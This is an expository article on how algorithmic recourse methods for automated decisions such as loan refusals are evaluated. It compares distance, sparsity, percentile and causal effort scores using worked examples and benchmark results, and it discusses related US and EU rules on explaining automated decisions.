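# Evaluating algorithmic recourse: distance, personal cost and coverage

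## What algorithmic recourse is and what its scores measure

Algorithmic recourse is a set of changes that a person could make to their own circumstances to turn an automated refusal into an acceptance. In the usual example, a bank's software rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what would get the next one approved. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, imagine a bank advising the applicant to raise her income by 10% and borrow 3% less. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argued that machine learning ought to study recourse in its own right. They gave a sample list of three changes for another applicant, any one of which would be enough: go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

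Researchers have since produced dozens of methods for computing such advice, and *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 of them in a single software framework. It scores each method on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and running time. Validity is the share of suggested profiles that the model accepts. Proximity is how close the suggested profile is to the applicant's present one, and sparsity is how few details it changes. Plausibility is how closely the profile resembles those of real people in the data. None of the five directly measures what the change would demand of the applicant, though most of the field uses closeness as a stand-in for this. Ten more hours of paid work a week is a small change in the data, but it is impossible for someone who looks after a disabled parent all day.

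### The lender's model

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here "accept" and "reject", using features, which are recorded facts such as income, debt or education. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. For example, an invented lender adds an applicant's weekly working hours to ten times her level of education, counting high school as 1, a bachelor's degree as 2, a master's as 3 and a doctorate as 4, and lends to anyone with at least 40 points. The profiles with exactly 40 points form the decision boundary, the line at which refusals turn into acceptances. An applicant who left education after high school and works 20 hours a week has 30 points. She can reach the boundary by working 30 hours a week or by earning a bachelor's degree.

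Most real models are harder to read than this. A method with black-box access can only submit profiles to the model and observe the decisions. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish such methods from those that also use gradients (how the model's output responds to a slight change in each feature) and those that need the complete model. The difference matters most when a search finds nothing. Ustun and colleagues use the weights of a linear classifier and a solver that either returns the lowest-cost permitted change or proves that there is none. A black-box search that finds nothing may have missed a possible change, so it cannot show that the applicant has no recourse.

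Both kinds of search usually assume that the model stays fixed, so that an applicant who spends two years on a degree will face the same rule when she reapplies.

### Where to end up and how to get there

Karimi and colleagues split the applicant's question in two: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile? The answer to the first is a counterfactual, a changed profile that the model would accept. Only the second answer gives her recourse. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still begins with the same two questions, using the example of a homeowner who wants to pay for a renovation.

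The two answers can differ greatly. Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East whose application for a US visa fails. A student with the same field and academic record but a different birthplace might well have received one. That counterfactual is realistic and informative about how the system treats people, but it is useless to the student because he cannot change his birthplace.

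A subtler gap arises because features depend on one another. Budde and colleagues give the example of advice to raise both salary and savings as if they were independent, when a higher salary would itself increase savings. Some features change only indirectly. People cannot set their own credit score, but they can shift it by regularly repaying a debt. To predict an action's effects, a method needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to the others, and Karimi and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot determine those equations. They found that most of the literature solves the easier problem of computing counterfactuals. As a result, many papers use "recourse" and "counterfactual" almost interchangeably. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021) describe recourse as something that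 users often receive as a set of counterfactuals.

### Four kinds of feature

A counterfactual's usefulness as advice depends first on which features it changes. Race is the standard example of an immutable feature, which a recourse method must leave unchanged. Other features can change in only one direction. A person with a master's degree can earn a doctorate but cannot go back to having only a bachelor's. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for finding recourse that survives changes to the model, treats debt the same way and allows it only to fall. Debt can also rise, so this restriction reflects what is sensible to advise rather than what is possible, and it shows that these labels involve some judgement. Working hours can change freely in either direction.

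Some features can be changed by people in general but not by a particular applicant. For example, a full-time carer cannot change their working hours. Budde and colleagues likewise argue against assuming that every loan applicant can change their income or the amount they request.

A programmer can handle race, education and working hours in general by going through the list of columns and writing one rule for each. This does not work for the carer, because a student and a carer who both work 20 hours a week have the same entry in the same column, and nothing else in the file distinguishes them. Someone has to ask them. The dispute about scores then becomes a dispute about information, because the lender's data may contain everything needed to predict repayment without showing which changes are open to the applicant.

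### The problem in symbols

Let *x* be the applicant's present profile and *x′* a changed one. Let *h* be the classifier, with *h*(*x′*) = 1 if it accepts, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of profiles that the applicant may move to. A recourse method looks for the *x′* that solves:

minimise *s*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *h*(*x′*) = 1 and *x′* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Schools of thought differ on the score *s*, which can be a distance between two profiles, the effort of the actions that lead from one to the other, or a cost specific to one person. In the causal version, the method chooses actions, and the causal model determines the resulting *x′*. A score is necessary because acceptance alone is too weak a test. Ustun and colleagues note that a model could give everyone a way to be accepted and yet require some people to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

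For the invented lender, suppose that *s* divides each change by the range of the feature and adds the results. If hours run from 0 to 80, ten more hours count as 10/80, or 0.125. One step up a three-step education scale counts as about 0.33. The method therefore recommends 30 hours of work, which has the lower score.

Budde and colleagues write the individual version of the problem with a subscript *u*, for the user, on both the cost and the set of feasible actions. They require the individual set to lie inside the general one, which in the notation used here is *A*ᵤ(*x*) ⊆ *A*(*x*). If the applicant is a full-time carer, *A*ᵤ(*x*) contains no profile with more working hours, so the answer becomes the bachelor's degree. If she has no time to study either, the problem has no solution and she has no recourse under the model. A method that uses only *A*(*x*) would still recommend that she work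 30 hours, and would still score 0.125, the same as for an applicant who could work those hours.

### When a method sets its own exam

Researchers often judge a method by the same quantity it minimises, so a method can rank first almost by definition. Yadav and colleagues criticise earlier work for using one cost function for all users, both to generate the advice and to grade it.

One of the 27 methods in *Recourse Bench*, published by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, searches for an accepted profile as near as possible to the applicant's own. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on up to 50 rejected cases from each dataset. On a linear model of credit default, its average distance was 0.128, the lowest of any method in the comparison, and the model accepted every profile it suggested. On a linear model of reoffending, it again had the lowest distance among the methods whose suggestions were all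 accepted. Ahmed and colleagues describe this distance as capturing the "overarching cost" of the recommended changes, and by that measure the method is the least demanding for applicants. However, on the credit data it changed an average of 7.7 features per person, while another method, CoGS, changed exactly one, at a distance of 0.331. Neither the distances nor the number of features changed can show which method's changes would be easier for people to make.

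Searching directly for the shortest distance does not guarantee the best distance score. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the linear credit model with a small neural network, Wachter's method found an accepted profile in only 70% of cases. APAS found one in every case, and its profiles were slightly closer (0.159 against 0.165). The distance scores therefore measure how well each method finds nearby profiles, but they are weak evidence about applicants.

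Methods that optimise personal costs run a similar risk. Yadav and colleagues had no data on what changes cost real users, so they sampled plausible cost functions to build their recommendations and tested them on simulated users with hidden costs. They also rightly checked what happens when the two sets of costs come from different distributions, but they had still invented both sets.

### What the data leave out

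The need to invent costs comes from the data. A few public datasets recur throughout the literature:

- **Adult-Income** holds US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high income.
- **COMPAS** holds records of criminal defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend.
- **German Credit** holds 1,000 loan cases from Germany with a label for good or bad credit risk.
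- **GiveMeSomeCredit** comes from a data-science competition in 2011, and the task is to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments.

None of these datasets records the personal cost of changing a feature. They list each person's features and an outcome, but they contain no follow-up of people who tried to change those features and no record of which ones they could have changed. The "rejected" people in Adult-Income did not apply for anything; they are the people for whom a model predicts a low income. Researchers must also decide which features to treat as fixed, and their choices can look odd. For COMPAS, Ahmed and colleagues fix age group, race and sex but leave criminal history changeable, so a method may earn a good score by advising a defendant to have fewer past offences.

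The law does little to fill the gap, since the US and EU provisions below require reasons or explanations but do not oblige a lender to find a change that the applicant is able to make. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the commentary on the credit rules by the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), has lenders disclose the principal reasons for a refusal but not how or why a factor counted. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices, one of them specifically about complex algorithms, with the date 12 May 2025, but the regulation itself remains. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit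 assessment* (2025), on a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, adds that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. Amendments to the EU's data rules were still under negotiation in late 2026, after the Council of the EU announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). When a listed high-risk system contributes to a harmful decision, Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendment to that Act postponed many high-risk duties to December 2027, but Article 86 appears to keep its original date of August 2026, because *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, identifies the postponed part as chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which does not include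 that article.

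## The case for scoring by distance and sparsity

A lender can use records it already holds to calculate the distance between an applicant's current profile and the suggested one. The calculation doesn't require a survey of users, knowledge of how the model works or a theory of what causes what. Researchers who use the same profiles and formula get the same number. Supporters consider distance a sensible proxy for effort, since most people would find it easier to earn an extra $500 than an extra $50,000.

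The best-known version of the case comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without explaining how the model works internally. They left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and convey to the public, and because they wanted to show "how far you can go with minimal assumptions".

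Apart from any link to effort, closeness can help applicants find errors in their files. An applicant who earns £45,000 can see from the bank's statement that her file contains a mistake. Wachter and colleagues argue that the sum of absolute differences between two profiles is a sensible way to model such errors, which makes the nearest accepted profile a good place to start looking for them.

Sparsity matters separately from distance because a list of changes to every feature would overwhelm the reader. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes close profiles as easier to reach and sparse ones as easier to understand. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that US credit notices give at most four reasons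 for a refusal, which follows a similar idea.

Barocas and colleagues criticize this kind of explanation, but they also supply one of the better arguments for scoring by distance. A lender trying to find out how hard a change would be for a particular applicant might have to ask about her health, her family and her plans for further study. They call collecting all this information a "privacy disaster", and a lender that scores by distance doesn't need to do it.

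### The nearest accepted profile

Let *f*(*x′*) be the model's numerical output for a changed profile, and let *y′* be the output that the applicant wants. Wachter and colleagues look for the *x′* that solves:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term measures how far the output still is from the target, and *d* measures how far the profile has moved. The number *λ* sets the balance between them, and when it is low, the search barely leaves the applicant's present profile. The program solves for *x′*, raises *λ* and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*. The search can get stuck on a profile that is better only than those near it, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative suggestions.

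For the distance, they divide the change in each feature *k* by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five borrowers earn $20,000, $22,000, $24,000, $30,000 and $120,000. The median income is $24,000. Their distances from it are $4,000, $2,000, $0, $6,000 and $96,000, and the median of these distances, $4,000, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). It would still be $4,000 if the top earner made $1 million. The more common standard deviation is about $38,500, almost entirely because of that one person. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD because it resists outliers in this way. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD also lets a feature that varies widely change more for the same distance.

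They had a separate reason for adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones. Squaring makes one change of 0.4 count twice as much as two changes of 0.2 (0.16 against 0.08), so a squared distance favours small adjustments to many features. With absolute changes the two options tie, and the search can put the whole change into the feature that moves the decision most per unit of distance. The resulting advice tends to be sparse and easier to communicate.

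They demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. One student had a GPA of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under a plain squared distance, the nearest profile with an average prediction had a GPA of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and an exam score of 20.6. The search changed the GPA more than the exam score because one point of either counted the same, although exam scores span a much wider range. For the same student and model, adjusting for each feature's standard deviation gave a GPA of 2.9 and a score of 34.1, while the MAD version left the GPA at 2.7 and raised the score to 34.9.

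For the two black students in the sample, the nearest profile also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and such evidence helps people contest a decision.

### The weights inside a distance

A small example shows the same sensitivity. Suppose the five borrowers above have 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 credit cards. The number of cards then has a range of 10 and a MAD of 2, while income has a range of $100,000 and a MAD of $4,000. A rejected applicant could qualify by raising her income by $5,000 or closing one card.

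| Scaling | Raise income by $5,000 | Close one card | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05 | 1 / 10 = 0.10 | Raise income |
| MAD | 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 | Close a card |

Closing one card counts as much as earning $10,000 more if the lender divides by the range, and as much as earning $2,000 more if it divides by the MAD. Neither figure is based on the experience of people who have tried to make either change. Dividing by the range also makes the advice depend on other borrowers' incomes. If the richest borrower earned $45,000 instead of $120,000, the income change would score 0.20 and closing a card would become the nearest option.

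A distance therefore implies how much effort different changes take, because it sets an exchange rate between every pair of features. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, scaling features by one lender's data makes a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while using another lender's data makes it equivalent to $10,000. They call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view. Ahmed and colleagues use the language of cost for it. In their small test of Wachter's method, MAD weights cut the movement in a feature they described as "high-cost" from 0.2383 to 0.0034.

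Leaving the features unscaled is still a judgement, as the GPA of 8.4 shows. Combining several measures also requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the weights. *GeCo* (2021), for example, uses a weighted mix of the number of features changed, the average change and the largest single change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many distances in use and warns that the choice significantly affects the results.

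Wachter and colleagues claimed less for their distance than many later users have, offering it as a "sensible first choice" that others should refine for the people and the task in question. A supporter can add that anyone can inspect the weights in a published formula, so an applicant or a regulator who thinks that closing a card is worth more than $2,000 of income can say so. This is a good reason to publish the scaling along with the scores, though it does not make one scaling more accurate than another.

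### Several options at once

If nobody knows the right weights, a lender can offer several different changes and let the applicant choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built this idea into a method called DiCE. It searches for *k* profiles *c*₁ to *c*ₖ together by minimising:

(1/*k*) Σᵢ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ det(**K**)

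The first term penalises profiles that the model would reject. The penalty stops once a profile is safely past the threshold, because pushing for a higher output would lead to larger changes than the applicant needs. The second term is proximity, the average distance between the profiles and the applicant's own.

The third term rewards diversity. **K** is a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + dist(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)) for each pair of options, and its determinant grows as the options move apart. With two options, the determinant is 1 − *a*², where *a* is the entry for the pair. It is 0 when the options are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Because the increase levels off, the search gains little reward from proposing extreme profiles just to make them different. Mothilal and colleagues set *λ*₁ to 0.5 and *λ*₂ to 1 after trying a range of values.

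Sparsity comes afterwards, since a count of changed features is awkward to minimise with gradients. The program takes the finished profiles and restores small numerical changes to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the model still accepts the result. The sparsity score is one minus the share of features changed, so higher is better. (In most other papers, including *Recourse Bench*, lower is better.)

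On 500 test cases from each of four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions were valid. With ten options per person on peer-to-peer loan data, DiCE's options were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those from simpler methods, but they were also further from the applicant. Mothilal and colleagues accept that no method can maximise both proximity and diversity. On the Adult-Income dataset, more than a third of the suggestions that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without adding any years to the person's age.

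A distance can leave out how hard a change is to make. DiCE, for example, counts any change of category as 1, so going from high school to a bachelor's degree is as far as going from high school to a doctorate. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but objected that a new degree is hard to get however many people have one. They concluded that users should ideally set the weights themselves. Although DiCE is a standard distance method, their conclusion is close to the view that each person needs a separate cost function.

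### Routes through real profiles

Wachter's method and DiCE both score only the final profile and ignore the steps needed to reach it. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object that the nearest accepted profile may be one that hardly anyone has, or one that the applicant cannot realistically reach. For example, a bank might tell a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary when she would first need new skills. Classifiers also tend to be less reliable on unusual profiles, where data are thin, so an applicant who reaches one may get the loan and then default.

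FACE suggests only profiles that already occur in the data. It links any two people whose profiles are close enough and gives each link a length:

*w*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = *g*(*p*((*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)/2)) · ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

Here *p* estimates the density of people around the midpoint between the two profiles, and *g* turns a high density into a low multiplier. Poyiadzi and colleagues used *g*(*z*) = −log *z* in their experiments. A standard shortest-path algorithm then looks for the shortest chain of links from the applicant to a profile in a well-populated region that the model accepts with enough confidence.

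Suppose a direct jump of length 1 crosses a region with a density of 0.1, while a detour of two steps, each of length 0.7, passes through regions with a density of 0.5. The jump scores 2.30 × 1 = 2.30 and the detour scores 0.69 × 1.4 = 0.97. FACE recommends the detour, although it is 40% longer. The applicant can also rule out certain changes, such as a divorce, and FACE deletes the links that depend on them.

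This improves on straight-line distance, but density is weaker evidence than it looks. The chain consists of different people, each recorded once. Somebody occupies every step between the applicant and the goal, but they may never have moved from one step to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the method on artificial points and on images of handwritten digits, in which a zero gradually turns into an eight, so their tests provide no evidence about applicants. The length of each link still depends on how the program scales the features.

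FACE's caution makes it do worse on the usual measures. On the linear credit-default model in *Recourse Bench*, its average distance was 0.387, three times that of Wachter's method (0.128), and it found an accepted profile in only 86% of cases. But its suggestions were closer to real people in the data, with an average distance of 0.112 to their five nearest neighbours, against 0.170 for Wachter's method. An applicant might reasonably prefer FACE's advice, but FACE would rank well down a table sorted by proximity.

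### Distance as current practice

Papers on newer methods still report the same kinds of score. *FlowCF* (2026) reports validity, the share of features changed and the average change in numerical features, and justifies the choice as consistent with the literature. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) give the main argument for a common standard in *CEL*. When research groups use different data splits, models and formulas, a method can appear better only because of how it was tested. They therefore compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions.

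Papers do not all measure distance in the same way. *FlowCF* scales numerical features by their standard deviations and averages the distance over accepted suggestions only, so a method that fails on the hardest cases can score better because those cases are left out. Furman and colleagues combine Euclidean distance for numbers with a count of changed categories. Distances reported in different papers therefore cannot be compared unless they come from the same benchmark.

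*Recourse Bench* covers 27 methods, the most of any of these benchmarks. Ahmed and colleagues run them on four datasets (Adult-Income, COMPAS, credit default and Boston house prices) with four types of model. Some methods do not work with some models, which leaves about 200 combinations. They test each combination on at most 50 rejected cases because the smaller datasets often contain no more than that. Most methods use the settings their inventors published.

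The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, after numerical features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is also a choice of weights. The benchmark stores a category such as occupation as several yes-or-no columns, so changing occupation switches one column off and another on. That counts as two changed features and a distance of √2, or about 1.41, while going from the shortest working week in the data to the longest counts as one changed feature and a distance of 1.

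Three methods illustrate the main results for the linear model on COMPAS, where the model accepted every suggestion that they made:

| Method | Features changed | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 1.0 | 0.162 | 0.889 |
| EMC-COLS | 1.0 | 0.169 | 96.909 |
| ROAR | 7.0 | 0.663 | 59.156 |

EMC-COLS, from Yadav and colleagues, searches for a set of options that would have a low cost under many different cost functions. ROAR searches for advice that will still work after the lender retrains its model, which the benchmark checks in a separate test. On these figures, EMC-COLS gives almost the same quality of advice as Wachter's method but takes about a hundred times as long. A supporter of distance could also read the result more generously and say that a method designed around personal costs ended up with few, small changes, as they would have predicted.

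That reading does not hold for the credit data, where there are 20 columns to choose from. On the linear model, EMC-COLS changed 1.6 features on average against 7.7 for Wachter's method, but its distance was about twice as large (0.254), so sparsity and proximity rank the two methods differently.

Some of the benchmark's figures need careful reading. If ROAR changes all seven COMPAS columns, it must be changing age group, race and sex, which the benchmark's rules hold fixed. DiCE's average distance on the linear COMPAS model is 0.348 in the main results but 1.245 in a check over four random samples of cases. The standard deviation across those samples was only 0.079, so the choice of cases cannot explain the gap. Distance scores can be reproduced, but only with the same settings.

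Ahmed and colleagues deserve credit for checking whether their versions of the methods reproduce the original papers' results. In their log for EMC-COLS, they report that 59 of 70 figures came within 15% of the published ones, and they list "LS Diversity FS@1 and PAC metrics" as important discrepancies. FS@1 (fraction satisfied) is here the share of simulated people whose lowest-cost option has a cost below 1, and PAC (population average cost) is the mean cost of each person's lowest-cost option. The wording suggests that at least part of the mismatch is in a variant used for comparison, not in the full method.

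The benchmark therefore calculates personal-cost scores only to check the code for EMC-COLS. It does not apply them to the other 26 methods or include them in the main results. The benchmark shows that EMC-COLS is slow and that its options are slightly further away than those from Wachter's method on COMPAS, but not whether they would have a lower personal cost, which Yadav and colleagues designed the method to achieve. Ahmed and colleagues concede that their distances are "ultimately proxies for true actionability" and say that a full assessment will often need studies with people.

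## The case for scoring the effort of actions

An applicant changes her profile by taking actions, such as getting a second job, paying off a credit card or waiting a year. Supporters of effort scoring argue that a score should measure the effort these actions take instead of the distance between the old and new profiles. They still give each action the same effort value for every applicant, so, as with distance, the lender doesn't have to interview each one.

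### A menu of permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues describe an action as a set of amounts to add to the applicant's features, with zero for anything she leaves alone. For each feature *j* that she can change, someone writes a menu of permitted changes *a*ⱼ₁, *a*ⱼ₂ and so on, and gives each one a price *c*ⱼₖ. An integer program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then picks from the menus. With the model's weights written as *w*ⱼ and its threshold as *t*, it amounts to:

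minimise Σⱼ Σₖ *c*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼₖ, subject to Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + Σₖ *a*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼₖ) ≥ *t* and Σₖ *v*ⱼₖ ≤ 1 for each *j*

The variable *v*ⱼₖ is 1 if the applicant makes change *k* to feature *j*, and 0 if she doesn't. The first condition requires the new profile to reach the threshold, and the second allows at most one choice from each menu.

Suppose a lender adds weekly hours to ten times the level of education and requires 40 points. An applicant has 30. She could add 5, 10 or 20 hours, with effort scores of 1, 2 and 6, or earn a bachelor's degree, with a score of 4. Five hours would leave her short, so the program chooses ten. Because each action has its own effort score, the score for twenty hours can be three times the score for ten, whereas it would be exactly twice as high under a plain distance measure.

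The programmer can also add rules that link features, such as allowing the applicant to change only one feature in a certain group. In Ustun and colleagues' tests, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. To give the applicant a choice, the method excludes the combination of features it has just used and solves the problem again. For one person rejected by a credit-card model, the resulting list began with raising the latest payment from $0 to $790. Other entries combined a smaller payment with changes such as one fewer month of low spending.

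### Pricing a change by percentile

Somebody still has to set the prices. Ustun and colleagues propose using percentiles, which show where a value ranks in the population. Let *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) be the share of people whose value for feature *j* is no higher than the applicant's. The maximum percentile shift is then:

cost(*a*; *x*) = maxⱼ |*Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ) − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)|

If the cheapest successful action costs 0.25, the applicant can't get the loan without moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

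They give two reasons for preferring this to an ordinary distance: it doesn't depend on the units of each feature, and it reflects how people are spread out in the population. The five borrowers from the previous section, who earn $20,000, $22,000, $24,000, $30,000 and $120,000, show what the second reason means in practice. Three applicants each raise their income by $5,000:

| Income before and after | Borrowers overtaken | Percentile shift | Distance scaled by range |
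|---|---|---|---|
| $21,000 to $26,000 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| $27,000 to $32,000 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $31,000 to $36,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The same raise counts as the most effort where borrowers' incomes are closest together, because it moves the applicant past more of them. Percentiles also avoid a problem with scaling by range, which depends on the highest income. The shifts in the table would stay the same if the richest borrower earned $45,000 instead of $120,000.

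Checking a model's maximum shift before adopting it can show a lender effects that accuracy alone would miss. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of cases. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In another test on 30,000 credit-card customers, they strengthened a setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39.

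A maximum does ignore everything except the largest change, so moving ten features by 20 percentiles costs no more than moving one. For lists of options, Ustun and colleagues therefore add up a logarithmic version over all the features:

cost(*a*; *x*) = Σⱼ |log[(1 − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ)) / (1 − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ))]|

The formula is meant to treat a change as harder the higher a person already ranks. Moving from the 50th percentile of income to the 55th costs |log(0.45/0.50)|, or about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs |log(0.05/0.10)|, or about 0.69, although both are shifts of five percentiles. The formula as originally printed lacks the absolute value, without which upward moves would have negative costs. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), which introduced the method ROAR, lists this formula among the commonly used costs.

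### Why rank is a poor measure of effort

A percentile shift measures the share of people an applicant overtakes, so it depends more on them than on her. In the table above, the raise from $31,000 to $36,000 gets an effort score of zero because nobody in the sample earns an amount in between. A larger sample would fill most such gaps, but raises across sparsely populated income ranges would still score low. If few people earn between $5,000 and $10,000 a year, the formula treats doubling an income of $5,000 as easy.

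The maximum shift also gives the same score to a move up and an equal move down. An applicant may be able to close a credit card in an afternoon but need a lender's consent to open one. The logarithmic version assumes that moves are harder near the top of the distribution. For debt, the opposite is usually true. Cutting debt from the 90th percentile to the 85th scores about 0.41, while cutting it from the 10th to the 5th scores about 0.05, so the person with the least left to repay gets the lowest score. A lender would have to rank debts in reverse to avoid this.

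The score must also weigh features against each other. By default, it treats moving one percentile in education as the same effort as moving one percentile in income. Ustun and colleagues state this assumption openly and suggest that an expert could adjust it, but then whoever writes the list would again be setting the weights.

A low effort score also can't make up for a poorly chosen set of allowed actions. In one of their tests, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependants as changeable. The changes suggested to a 28-year-old included raising the number of times she had paid 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. No sensible adviser would recommend this, even if the change scored as low effort because it moved her past few other people.

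They also mention that an applicant might make every change on their list and still be rejected because a feature not on the list had changed in the meantime. They treat this mainly as a matter of what to disclose, but some of those other changes are predictable consequences of following the advice.

### Charging only for what the person does

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, base their argument on these consequences. People act on some features, and other features follow. They describe an action as an intervention, which sets one or more features to new values and lets the rest respond through a causal model. The cost covers only the features that the person acts on:

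cost(*A*; *x*) = Σᵢ∈*I* |*δ*ᵢ| / *R*ᵢ

Here *I* is the set of features acted on, *δ*ᵢ is the change to feature *i* and *R*ᵢ is that feature's range. The method searches for the action *A* that takes the least effort and leads to an accepted profile once all its effects have occurred.

For an invented example, suppose that a lender requires income plus savings of at least 100. An applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 20, and each extra unit of income adds 0.25 to savings. Both features have the same range, so the calculation can leave it out. It has three steps:

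1. Work out what is particular to her. Her income accounts for 0.25 × 60 = 15 of her savings, so the other 5 come from something else, and the model holds that amount fixed.
2. Apply the action. She raises her income by 16, to 76.
3. Predict the rest. Her savings become 0.25 × 76 + 5 = 24, and 76 + 24 = 100.

Her profile has moved by 20, but she took only one action, which required 16 units of effort. A distance score would also count the 4-unit rise in her savings. It would give the same score of 20 to a profile with an income of 80 and savings of 20, so a method that minimises distance might lead her to raise her income by 20. Her savings would then rise to 25, giving her a total of 105, and she would have done more than she needed to.

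In Karimi and colleagues' example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds her salary to five times her balance and requires a total of $225,000. The example assumes that people save 30% of any extra salary. A method without a causal model recommends that she save another $5,000. The causal method recommends that she earn another $10,000, which would also add $3,000 to her savings. The second option moves her further from her current salary and balance, yet Karimi and colleagues calculate that it takes about half as much effort. Ranking the two recommendations by distance would therefore put the harder one first.

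However, the "half" depends on how the costs are scaled. Dividing them by ranges makes a dollar of savings count as much as about four dollars of salary. The same kind of exchange rate made distances hard to interpret, and the causal model doesn't justify it. The model only identifies which changes should have no cost.

Advice that ignores the consequences of actions can also fail outright. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. If every 100 metres of altitude also lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve at all. They prove that, except in special cases, making the changes a counterfactual specifies produces that counterfactual only if the changed features affect no others.

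They then tested the method on German Credit, using four features and equations fitted to the data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the usual approach amounted to waiting six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 rejected applicants, the usual advice took 39% more effort on average than the causal advice under one type of model and 65% more under another.

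These percentages show less than they seem to. The causal method searches for the lowest-cost action under the assumed equations, and Karimi and colleagues prove that no action taken from a counterfactual can have a lower cost under them. The experiment could only show how large the gap was, and it measured the gap with the same cost formula that the method minimises. It also didn't involve people carrying out the actions, such as waiting a year or applying for a smaller loan.

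### What counts as one action

The cost also depends on whether an action replaces existing habits or adds to them. Suppose the applicant in the invented example raises her income by 10 and also increases her savings. The extra income alone would take her savings to 22.5. If the action sets her savings at 30, the formula counts the whole rise of 10, and the total cost is 20. If the action adds to what she already saves, she needs only 7.5 more to reach 30, and the total is 17.5. Karimi and colleagues allow both kinds of action. Their example of the second is borrowing from family, which a person can do while saving as before. Someone has to decide which kind applies to each feature before the search begins.

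Real actions don't always match the columns of a dataset. Finding a better-paid job, for example, changes both a person's income and her length of employment. Karimi and colleagues left such cases for later work. Their formula scores changes to features, so it would need another rule to score a job search. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* adds that effects take time and that most causal methods leave this out. The applicant whose raise lifts her savings from 20 to 24 has to wait for those savings to build up before she can reapply.

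### When the causal graph is unknown

A more basic objection is that the lender isn't given the causal model. The model needs equations and a graph with an arrow from each feature to those it directly affects. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true model is rarely known. They also point out, fairly, that ignoring causes doesn't avoid the problem. A method that treats features as independent in effect assumes that the graph has no arrows, or that people can keep the other features fixed without effort.

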